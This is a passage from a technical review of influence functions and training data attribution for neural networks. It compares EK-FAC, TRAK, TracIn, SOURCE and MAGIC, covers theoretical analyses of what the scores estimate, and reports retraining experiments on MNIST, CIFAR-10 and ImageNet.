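EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) corrects part of this error. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, the directions along which its curvature acts independently, but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data. In the single-weight example, this gives exactly 9 and 41. Damping only requires adding $\lambda$ to each measured curvature. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

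EK-FAC still takes its directions from K-FAC. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* gives an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on the curvature values, and concludes that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. But the derivation assumes that K-FAC's directions are the true ones, which is the most doubtful part of the approximation. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was only about as accurate as LiSSA at estimating the proximal Bregman response, though it was far faster when there were several queries.

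Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need a further approximation. They apply the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, so a weight's gradient is a sum over tokens, whose contributions may be correlated. Grosse and colleagues computed $A$ and $S$ as though the tokens were independent, but used the full sums to measure the curvature along each direction. They also left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, so they missed any influence that acts through them. For a square layer, EK-FAC stores about three times as many numbers as the layer has weights, and Grosse and colleagues had to divide each layer into smaller blocks for the largest models.

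### The gradients of the training data

Once $s$ takes little computation, the bottleneck is the training examples' gradients. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining the model, and a simple implementation would repeat this for every query.

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. The first used TF-IDF, a standard search technique that favours passages sharing rare words with the query, to pick 10,000 candidates. It is fast, but it misses influential passages that share few words with the query. The second computed each training gradient once and compared it with many queries before discarding it. Hundreds of copies of $s$ won't fit in memory, so they compressed each layer's part of $s$ into a rank-32 matrix, the product of one tall thin table and one short wide one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces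 a million numbers to 64,000. The compression barely changed the influence scores. They searched at least 10 million passages this way for most of their results, which was still a fraction of the corpus.

### Random projection

Another option is to shrink the gradients before dealing with curvature at all. Multiplying a gradient by a random matrix reduces it from $p$ numbers to $k$, perhaps a few thousand, and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The curvature matrix then has only $k$ rows. TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced along with the LDS, works as follows for a classifier with two classes:

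1. Approximate the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, near their trained values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the output.
2. Project each of these gradients to $k$ numbers, written $\phi_i$ for training example $i$ and $\phi_q$ for the query.
3. Apply a simplified Newton step for logistic regression:
$$\tau_i=\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$
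Here $\Phi$ stacks the projected training gradients, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$.
4. Repeat with several independently trained models and average.

The full Newton step would also weight each example in $\Phi^\top\Phi$ by $p_i(1-p_i)$ and divide the score by $1-h_i$, a leverage correction. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that Park and colleagues dropped both because neither affected how well the scores predicted retrained models' outputs.

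The projection adds random error. For two gradients of length 1, the typical error in their dot product is about $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.03 when $k$ is 1,000. This is small for a closely related pair. But in a search through a million unrelated examples, a few would have dot products of about 0.15 by chance and might outrank examples with a weak but real connection. A matrix that projects a billion parameters to 1,000 numbers has $10^{12}$ entries, so software generates it in pieces rather than storing it.

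TrackStar (Chang et al., 2025) applies projection to language models. According to *Under the Influence*, it estimates curvature by averaging products of projected gradients from both the training data and the queries, and it treats separate blocks of the network as independent. Fitting the curvature takes one pass over the training gradients, as it does for K-FAC, and EK-FAC's correction takes a second pass. *Under the Influence* applied K-FAC to projected gradients and left out the correction, which had not clearly improved its results.

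### Dropping curvature altogether

The cheapest approach replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so that a training example's score is the dot product of its gradient with the query's. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds up such dot products over the course of training. If the network takes a step of size $\eta$ down the gradient of example $z$, the loss on the query falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L(q)^\top\nabla L(z)$. TracIn sums this over checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

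$$\sum_t\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

Leaving out the curvature can change how training examples are ranked. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the query's gradient is $(1,1)$. Two training examples with gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.1)$ have dot products of 1 and 0.1 with the query's gradient. Dividing by the curvature gives scores of 1 and 10, which reverses the order. TracIn uses more of the training history, but it does not account for how later steps amplify or undo the effect of an earlier one. Hammoudeh and Lowd do not count TracIn among the methods that estimate the leave-one-out effect.

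### Relative influence and unit normalisation

Influence scores are proportional to the size of the training example's gradient, whichever curvature a method uses, so the same few outliers may top the list for every query. Such a list does little to explain why a network labelled a particular photograph "fish".

In 2020, Barshan and colleagues proposed relative influence, which divides the score by the size of the parameter change that the example causes:

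$$I_{\text{rel}}(z,q)=\frac{\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\rVert}.$$

It measures how much of an example's total effect is on this query. Unit normalisation is similar, but scales both the example's and the query's gradients to length 1, usually after adjusting them for curvature. The score is then their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. *Under the Influence* normalises all its scores this way to stop a few very large gradients from dominating.

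For example, suppose the query's gradient is $(1,0)$, an outlier's is $(10,10)$, and an ordinary example's is $(1,0)$. If we ignore curvature, the outlier's dot product with the query is 10 and the ordinary example's is 1, but their cosine similarities are 0.71 and 1. Normalisation therefore ranks the ordinary example first, even though removing the outlier would change the query's loss about ten times as much.

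A normalised score therefore no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect. In the three-point example, where the model has a single parameter, all three points would get a relative influence of the same size, although removing them has very different effects. Adding up the scores to predict the effect of removing a group is also no longer justified. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly can rank first because its gradient, though tiny, happens to point in the right direction. Normalisation is better suited to finding training examples that resemble the query in what they teach the model than to predicting the effect of removing them.

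### Following the training run

All the influence-function methods above use only the parameters at the end of training. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the steps that the training algorithm actually took. Suppose that every time example $z$ appears in training, we multiply its gradient by $1-\epsilon$, so that $\epsilon=1$ removes it. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters after step $t$ with respect to $\epsilon$, taken at $\epsilon=0$. Differentiating one training step gives

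$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $B$ is the number of examples in each batch and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. The last term appears only when $z$ is in that batch. The first term carries the earlier effect forward, shrinking it in directions where the curvature is positive.

We can apply this recursion to the line fitted to $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$, starting from a slope of 0 and using all three points at each step, with $\eta=0.1$. The slope is 0.767 after one step and 1.176 after two. For the point $(3,6)$, the recursion gives $r_1=-0.6$ and $r_2=-0.69$. If training stops after two steps, removing the point changes the slope by −0.87. An influence function calculated at the same slope gives −0.53, because it assumes that training has finished. If training continues, $r_t$ approaches −0.230, which is exactly the influence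 function's value at the final slope. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result for long training runs without requiring the loss to be convex.

The recursion also handles training in stages. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, consider a network trained on one dataset and then on another. An influence function for the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, but the network may have partly forgotten the first.

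The difficulty is the memory required. Running the recursion forward for one training example or group takes little memory, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out, because it needs only the current parameters and $r_t$. But each example or group needs its own $r_t$. HyDRA, an earlier method that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe, tracks one for every example and so needs memory proportional to $np$. Running the calculation backward from the query covers all the training examples at once, but needs the parameters from every step. For a billion parameters and 10,000 steps, that is 40 terabytes. Some researchers have saved memory by unrolling only the last pass through the data, but this misses the effect of removing an example from earlier passes.

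### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE to approximate the recursion from a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and assumes that gradients and Hessians vary randomly around fixed averages within each. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that this independence assumption lets the long product of matrices factor into repeated terms, which matrix exponentials can then approximate. Over a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the result is roughly

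$$r_{\text{end}}\approx e^{-\eta K\bar H}\,r_{\text{start}}+\frac1n\big(I-e^{-\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g,$$

where $\bar H$ is the average Hessian in the segment and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of $z$. In practice, EK-FAC supplies the curvature.

The second term is an influence function damped by the finite length of training, which limits the effect of flat directions. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, an influence function multiplies the gradient by $1/\sigma$, while SOURCE multiplies it by $(1-e^{-\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. With $\eta K=100$, the two agree when $\sigma=1$. When $\sigma=0.001$, the influence function multiplies the gradient by 1,000 and SOURCE multiplies it by about 95, because training didn't last long enough for the parameters to move further.

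Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, so SOURCE took roughly as much computation as six EK-FAC calculations. SOURCE has the same errors as EK-FAC and adds its own whenever the gradients change a lot within a segment, as they often do early in training.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative through the whole training run exactly. They first fix every source of randomness, so that the same data always produce the same model. An algorithm called REPLAY then works backward:

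1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss at the end of training.
2. Recover the network's state and the batch from the previous step. The state includes any running averages that the training algorithm keeps, as well as the parameters.
3. Calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the query's loss through this step.
4. Convert the gradient from step 1 into a gradient with respect to the earlier state, and go back another step.
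5. On reaching the start of training, add up each example's contributions.

REPLAY stores only a small number of states, which grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps $T$, and recomputes the rest. In theory this takes about $T+T\log T$ training steps. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom put the computation at three to five times that of training the model. For a single query on a small image network, TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer than MAGIC. But they can reuse most of their work for further queries, while MAGIC has to repeat its computation for each one, so 1,000 queries would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

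MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the derivative. Otherwise, the exact derivative at the original data weights poorly predicts the effect of changing them even slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is often enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then omit any effect the data had during those first steps.

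MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but it only approximates the effect of removing data. It extrapolates along a straight line, and its predictions become less accurate as a larger share of the data is removed. Its results also apply to one particular model. To estimate the average effect over random starting points, a researcher would have to run MAGIC on several models and average the results.

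### Several queries in one replay

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation MAGIC needs when there are many queries. It arranges the influences in a table with one row per query and one column per training example. MAGIC fills in one row per replay. But because differentiation is linear, a replay that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their rows. If two queries have nearly proportional influences, a single replay can be enough for both.

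The method uses $B$ replays to measure $B$ such mixtures, then approximates each row by the closest combination of them. To find that combination, it needs to know how much each unknown row overlaps with each measurement. One additional forward pass through training per measurement gives these overlaps for all the queries at once, so the total compute is somewhat more than $B$ replays.

The choice of mixtures depends on the purpose. MAGE chooses the mixtures that capture most of the variation among the queries' gradients. This minimizes the total error in the reconstructed table, but queries with large influences dominate that total. SPELL rescales the queries so that they count about equally, which suits the LDS because the LDS averages over queries regardless of their scale. Using fewer replays than queries loses considerable accuracy. On a small image network with 500 queries, SPELL kept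 a little over a third of MAGIC's LDS with 50 replays and half with 100.

In the table below, "final parameters" means the parameters of one trained model unless stated otherwise. The methods listed from conjugate gradients to gradient similarity also need one gradient per training example to turn their results into scores.

| Method | Curvature used | Information needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
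| Conjugate gradients | Hessian or Gauss–Newton, through products | Final parameters | One pass over the data per iteration, for each query |
| LiSSA | The same, from random batches | Final parameters | Often thousands of steps for each query |
| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Gauss–Newton, factored within each layer | Final parameters | One or two fitting passes, then little per query |
| TRAK | Products of projected gradients | Final parameters of several models | Training the models, then one pass over the data for each |
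| TrackStar | Products of projected gradients, in blocks | Final parameters | One fitting pass, then little per query |
| Gradient similarity | None | Final parameters | No fitting |
| TracIn | None | Checkpoints and learning rates | One gradient per training example at each checkpoint |
| Full unrolling | Hessian at every step | Every training step | One forward run per example or group, or storage of every state |
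| SOURCE | Gauss–Newton, averaged over segments | A few checkpoints | About one EK-FAC calculation per checkpoint |
| MAGIC | Exact, at every step | A smooth, repeatable training run | Three to five training runs per query |
| MAGE and SPELL | Exact, at every step | The same as MAGIC | $B$ replays and $B$ forward passes for all queries |

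## What the score estimates in a neural network: the mathematical analyses

Neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind the influence function formula, but the formula still gives a score for every training example when used with damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix. In 2022, Bae and colleagues worked out what that score estimates. They started with full retraining without the example and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence function. This split the discrepancy between the two into five parts, which they could measure separately.

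### From retraining to the influence estimate

The warm-start gap depends on where retraining begins. Leave-one-out retraining usually begins from the original random parameters, a cold start. An influence function uses only information about the loss near the trained parameters, so it is closer to a warm start, in which training resumes from those parameters with the example removed. If the loss has one minimum, both starts lead to it.

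When the loss has several minima, retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters (a warm start) may give different results. Suppose a model predicts $ax_1+bx_2$, and its two training examples have inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and outputs 1 and 3. Training from $a=b=0$ reaches $a=1$, $b=2$, which fits both examples exactly. If the second example is removed, retraining from zero gives $a=1$ but leaves $b$ at 0, because $b$ doesn't affect the prediction for the remaining example. A warm start leaves $b$ at 2 for the same reason. Removing the example therefore changes $b$ by −2 or 0, depending on the starting point. The influence estimate is 0, matching the warm start, because the trained model fits the removed example exactly and so that example's gradient is zero.

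The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal has the same effect as adding a penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\theta^s$ is the vector of trained parameters. The penalty keeps the new parameters close to the trained ones, much as stopping after a limited number of steps would.

The non-convergence gap appears when training stops before reaching a minimum. In the three-point example from earlier, the slope is 1.176 after two training steps. If we remove $(1,1)$ and train to convergence, the slope rises by 0.517 to 1.692. But the extra training would have raised it by 0.467 even with all three points, so the removal accounts for only 0.049. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of the extra training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect because they leave it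 out.

The remaining two parts are the linearisation error, which comes from extrapolating from the rate of change at $\epsilon=0$ to full removal, and the solver error, which comes from computing the inverse Hessian product only approximately. For example, stopping LiSSA early in effect adds more damping.

Bae and colleagues call the first three parts gaps because each is the difference between the results of two experiments that a researcher could run. For example, a cold start and a warm start both have exact results, so the difference between them is not a mistake in either. The last two parts are errors because each is the difference between an estimate and the quantity it should match.

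To measure the five parts, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the models' outputs after each intermediate experiment. All five parts were small for regularised logistic regression. In the neural networks, which ranged from small fully connected ones to image classifiers and a two-layer transformer, the three gaps were the largest parts, and the two errors were at least ten times smaller for most of the networks. The transformer had trained for only 10 passes through its data, and non-convergence was its largest gap.

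They also varied the settings of one small image classifier. Wider networks had less linearisation error, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and a stronger penalty on large parameters reduced the total discrepancy. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error. More damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. A user who raises the damping until the solver works well therefore gets a more accurate estimate of a quantity that is further from the result of retraining.

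### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues absorbed the three gaps into a new target, the proximal Bregman response. Write $f(\theta,x)$ for the network's output on input $x$. The response to down-weighting the example $z$ by $\epsilon$ is

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

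The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. It measures them by the Bregman divergence,

$$D_i(u,u^s)=\ell(u,y_i)-\ell(u^s,y_i)-\nabla\ell(u^s,y_i)^\top(u-u^s),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss as a function of the output, $u^s$ is the old output and $u$ the new one. The divergence is the loss at the new output minus a straight-line forecast of that loss from the old output. When the loss is convex in the output, as the usual losses are, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the output stays the same. For half the squared error it is simply $\frac12(u-u^s)^2$, so the true label drops out. For a classifier, minimising this term is equivalent to training on the same inputs with the labels replaced by the model's own predicted probabilities.

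The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, which pushes the model to undo what it learned from that example. The third is the proximity penalty.

At $\epsilon=0$, the trained parameters $\theta^s$ minimise the whole expression, because both penalties are zero there. This is true whether or not training had converged. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ then follows without any further approximation, because the Hessian term that it drops is multiplied by the slope of the loss in the output, and the Bregman divergence has zero slope at the old output. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, as in the original derivation, gives

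$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

Researchers already used this damped Gauss–Newton formula for large networks, usually introducing it as a practical fix. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that it gives the exact influence for this other target.

The three-point example shows how much the possible targets can differ. The table gives the change in slope from removing $(1,1)$ when training stopped after two steps, with the slope at 1.176.

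| Experiment | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| Train from a slope of 0 for two steps without the point | −0.027 |
| Continue from 1.176 to convergence without the point | +0.517 |
| Proximal Bregman response, without damping | +0.014 |
| Influence function | +0.013 |

The influence function is about 7% below the proximal Bregman response, but has the opposite sign to two-step retraining. At the start of training, the point $(1,1)$ helps pull the slope up from zero. By the time the slope reaches 1.176, it is too steep for that point, which now pulls it down. The influence function reflects only the second effect.

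On the image classifiers that Bae and colleagues tested, influence estimates correlated strongly with the proximal Bregman response and hardly at all with retraining. They concluded that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed, and that this quantity could replace retraining as the standard for judging approximations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the response as a way to avoid unrealistic assumptions, but *Under the Influence* still gives the leave-one-out effect as the target.

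### What a user may want instead

Bae and colleagues argue that many uses of influence functions, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, don't need the exact leave-one-out effect. That seems right for finding mislabelled data, because a person will check the top-ranked examples anyway.

The proximal Bregman response is a less convincing guide for someone deciding whether to delete a document from a training set, who wants to know what the model would have been like without it. The response describes a finished model that is pushed to do worse on the document while its other predictions are held in place. If the document taught the model something general, removing it would change many predictions at once, but the first term of the response's objective penalises such changes on the training data.

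Influence functions can also miss the effect of examples that the model fits perfectly. In the two-parameter example, the model predicts 2 for the input $(0,1)$, but it would predict 0 if training had never included the second training example. The influence function still gives that training example a score of zero, because the model has no remaining error on it. A classifier's loss rarely reaches exactly zero, but its gradient can become tiny on examples the classifier has memorised.

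A high score is therefore better treated as a hypothesis about which change to the data would matter, and retraining can test it. Without that test, even an accurate estimate of the proximal Bregman response doesn't establish what deleting the data would do.

### How long a predicted effect lasts

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) reached a more restrictive conclusion in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They examined five assumptions behind influence estimates and found ways around four of them.

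1. The loss is strictly convex. They proved that an invertible Hessian is enough. Near a point where the gradient is zero, the reweighted loss has another such point, and the influence function gives the rate at which it moves. But nothing guarantees that retraining would end up there.
2. The Hessian is safe to invert. In their image network, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularization was around 0.0001, far too small to compensate. They recommend using only the directions with the largest curvature, positive or negative.
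3. The path of training doesn't matter. Methods that follow the training steps avoid this assumption.
4. The effects of separate training steps simply add up. TracIn assumes this. Adding the term it leaves out gives the recursion used in unrolled differentiation.
5. The parameter change stays proportional to the change in the example's weight. They found no way around this one.

To analyse the fifth assumption, they trained two copies of a model with the same batches, giving some of the data slightly different weight in one of them. If $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

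$$C\epsilon S\,(1+e^{2AS}),$$

where $C$ limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. With $A=1$, doubling $S$ from 1 to 2 makes the bound 13 times larger. For any fixed length of training, a small enough $\epsilon$ would still keep the copies close, but removing an example fixes $\epsilon$ at $1/n$.

An upper bound may be far too pessimistic, so they measured the distance directly. The distance did grow exponentially, both in BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify sentences, and in a ResNet image classifier. The growth was fast at first and then slower.

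They then tested how long the predictions stayed useful. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they gave one training example slightly less weight, continued training, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss after every step. They used 32 training examples and 16 test examples at a time. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and faded more slowly. The correlation also faded for two other transformers.

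Schioppa and colleagues concluded that an influence score can predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, but not of retraining. They proposed using the scores within this limit to correct wrong predictions. Their method takes the 50 training examples that most support a wrong prediction, changes their labels to the right answer for the query, and fine-tunes the model on them for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected many more mistakes than relabelling random examples that had the same original label, but with the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2%.

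They also criticise Bae and colleagues for relying on convexity. This applies to the derivation that starts from ordinary retraining, which assumes a strongly convex loss. The criticism is weaker for the proximal Bregman response itself, which only requires the loss to be convex in the network's outputs. With such a loss, damping makes the curvature at $\theta^s$ positive in every direction, so a small enough $\epsilon$ moves the minimum smoothly. Whether $1/n$ is small enough depends on the network.

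Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found a similar limit in methods that follow the training steps. These methods estimate the effect of leaving an example out of one step and repeating the rest of training as before. The error grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, even after the researchers corrected an earlier method that treated AdamW, a standard training algorithm, as plain gradient descent.

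The effect of a training example can also depend on when the model encounters it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) argues that data that help a network learn the category "dog" early in training may later make it harder for the network to tell a poodle from a terrier. An influence function computed at the final parameters gives each example a single score for both periods.

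### A distribution of trained models

Schioppa and colleagues kept the randomness of training fixed, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues include it in their analysis. Because the starting parameters and batches are random, a dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models, and each training run draws one sample from it. Their distributional attribution tries to predict how removing an example changes this distribution. A researcher can choose to measure the change in the average output, the change in its variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

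The choice affects which example is most influential. In one small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it less but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

Influence functions enter as a limit of unrolled differentiation. Recall that $r_t$ is the derivative of the parameters after step $t$ with respect to an example's weight. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove their result for stochastic gradient descent with independently drawn batches, under six conditions:

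1. The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded, and neither changes too abruptly as the parameters move.
2. The learning rates shrink, but slowly. Their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite, as with $1, \frac12, \frac13$ and so on.
3. The parameters and the derivative $r_t$ stay bounded throughout training.
4. At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in directions where the training loss is flat.
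5. The curvatures at the minima may be zero, but those that are not zero stay above some fixed positive number.
6. From any point near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges, and does so fast enough.

None of these requires the loss to be convex or to have a single minimum. If training approaches local minima and not saddle points, then with probability 1 the derivative $r_t$ approaches values of the form

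$$\frac1n H^+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)+r_{\text{flat}},$$

where $\theta^*$ is a local minimum. The pseudoinverse $H^+$ divides by the curvature where there is some and ignores the flat directions. The first term is therefore an influence function, and $r_{\text{flat}}$ is a shift along the flat directions that depends on the path of training. If training approaches a saddle point, they expect $r_t$ to diverge.

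Because of this result, a researcher can train several models on the full dataset, shift each by its own influence function, and treat the shifted models as approximate samples from the distribution of models trained without the example. For a small network that predicted concrete strength, the influence function's predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 with those of unrolled differentiation late in training. The flat directions, which the influence function omits, hardly affected the outputs.

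A second derivation of the same formula does not follow the training steps. It assumes that the final parameters have a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta J(\theta)}$, where $J$ is the training loss. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the global minima. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, in this limit and for a small enough $\epsilon$, no smooth shift of the parameters matches the distribution for the reweighted loss better than the shift given by the influence function.

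The conditions are much weaker than convexity, but they still exclude some of the behaviour seen in practice. The third requires $r_t$ to stay bounded, but the copies that Schioppa and colleagues compared moved apart exponentially. The fifth is doubtful for networks whose curvatures cluster near zero.

The theorem also concerns a derivative, not the effect of removing an example entirely. In the two-parameter example, training eventually brings $b$ to 2 if the second training example has any positive weight, however small, but leaves $b$ at 0 if that example is removed. The derivative is therefore zero in the limit, which matches the influence function but does not reflect the effect of removal. Averaging over more training runs from the same starting point would not change this.

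Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a different explanation for the low correlations others had found with leave-one-out retraining, which is that the effect of one example is small compared with the noise. If removing an example raises the average loss by 0.01, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it to reduce the standard error to half the effect. They retrained a network many times without each of several examples and found that the predicted and actual outputs clearly correlated when averaged over runs, although the results of individual runs didn't.

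### Attribution for one particular model

An average over possible models is of limited use to someone who wants to explain the behaviour of a model already in use. Ilyas and Engstrom make this precise by splitting the expected error of any prediction $\hat g$ of a model's output $g$ after a change to the data:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat g-g)^2\big]=\big(\hat g-\mathbb E[g]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(g).$$

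A better attribution method can reduce the first term. The second term is the variation between training runs on the same data, which no method based on the data alone can predict. Single-model attribution removes this variation by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness. The question of how this model would have turned out with different data then has one exact answer.

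A method that perfectly predicted the effect on each individual model would also give the average effect, but a method could predict the average exactly and still be wrong about every individual model.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues doubt that fixing the randomness is enough for ordinary influence functions. A tiny change early in training can lead the network to a different minimum, and deleting an example can shift every later example into a different batch. When they used influence functions to choose 5,000 training images to remove, accuracy improved more if they chose by the average score over 10 models than if they chose separately for each model.

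Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem with the batches by leaving the example in place and setting its weight to zero. They limit the sensitivity to small changes by requiring smooth training. Whether training is smooth can depend on small details. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a model with 86 million parameters whose results depended on a small constant in the training algorithm. The scores were not finite when the constant was zero and were accurate when it was $10^{-6}$, but at $10^{-4}$ the model no longer learned arithmetic.

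### The possible questions

Two methods can therefore disagree even if both are exact. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a regularised logistic regression on pictures of clothing, a model simple enough to compute the quantities accurately. The ranking of training examples by their effect after one further training step was almost unrelated to the ranking from the inverse Hessian. Measuring the effect on the model's raw score for a class, instead of on its loss, also changed the ranking considerably. They recommend specifying three things before comparing methods: the behaviour to explain, the change to the training data, and the training that follows the change.

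All the questions below assume that removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when a model's behaviour determines what data it receives next.

| Question about a training example | What stays fixed | Methods aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| What would new models be like on average without it? | The training procedure, but not its randomness | Repeated retraining; scores averaged over several models |
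| How much more or less would new models vary without it? | The same | Influence functions or unrolled differentiation, applied to many runs |
| How would this model have turned out without it? | Starting parameters, data order and all other randomness | MAGIC |
| What if one training step had left it out? | Everything before that step, and the batches after it | Unrolled differentiation from that step |
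| How would this model change if it had to do worse on the example? | The model's other predictions and its parameters, approximately | Damped Gauss–Newton influence functions, including EK-FAC |
| What would one more training step on it do? | The current parameters as the starting point | Gradient similarity |

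## Experiments that delete training data and retrain

The direct test of an influence estimate is to delete the training example, retrain the network and measure how much the query's loss changes. Researchers who have done this since 2017 report correlations between estimated and actual effects that range from nearly 1 to below zero. The correlations vary partly because the networks differ, and partly because the researchers deleted different examples and restarted training from different points.

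### The 2017 checks

Koh and Liang began with logistic regression on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took one misclassified digit as the query and retrained the model separately without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Even a single LiSSA run was enough to find the most influential images.

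They then tested a convolutional network, which finds patterns by sliding small filters across an image. It had only about 2,600 parameters, but its loss was not convex. They removed the 100 most influential images one at a time, and after each removal continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. This test gave the correlation of 0.86 mentioned at the start.

The warm start made the test easier to pass. So did choosing the images with the largest estimated influence, since these are likely to have large actual effects, which stand out from the random variation in training.

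### Iris to ImageNet

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on increasingly large networks. They started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, and a network small enough for them to compute its Hessian exactly. Their query was the test flower with the highest loss, and they compared estimated and actual effects for the top sixth of the training examples.

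The result depended heavily on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian also had no inverse until the researchers added damping. In deeper networks, increasing the penalty from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. But in a small convolutional network like Koh and Liang's, trained on a tenth of MNIST, the correlation started to fall once the penalty exceeded 0.01.

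In that network, the rank correlation also depended heavily on the choice of examples. For the most influential training images, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query. It was much lower for training images with less extreme scores, at the 30th percentile.

Basu and colleagues then tested standard image networks trained on all of MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they deleted the 40 most influential training images one at a time and continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. The table lists the networks roughly from shallow to deep and gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

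| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The correlation falls steadily with depth on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it is mostly higher than on MNIST, and for three of the networks it is higher without weight decay. The researchers suggest that a network of a given size has less spare capacity on CIFAR-10, but they say the exact reasons are hard to establish. Each figure comes from one query and 40 deletions. Two unrelated lists of 40 numbers have a correlation of at least 0.22, positive or negative, about one time in six. The 0.22 for ResNet-50 is therefore not clearly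 different from zero, and small differences between rows mean little.

The largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 and picked two test photographs at random. For each, they deleted the 50 most influential training photographs one at a time, continuing training for two epochs (passes through the data) after each deletion. The correlations were below 0.15 for both test photographs.

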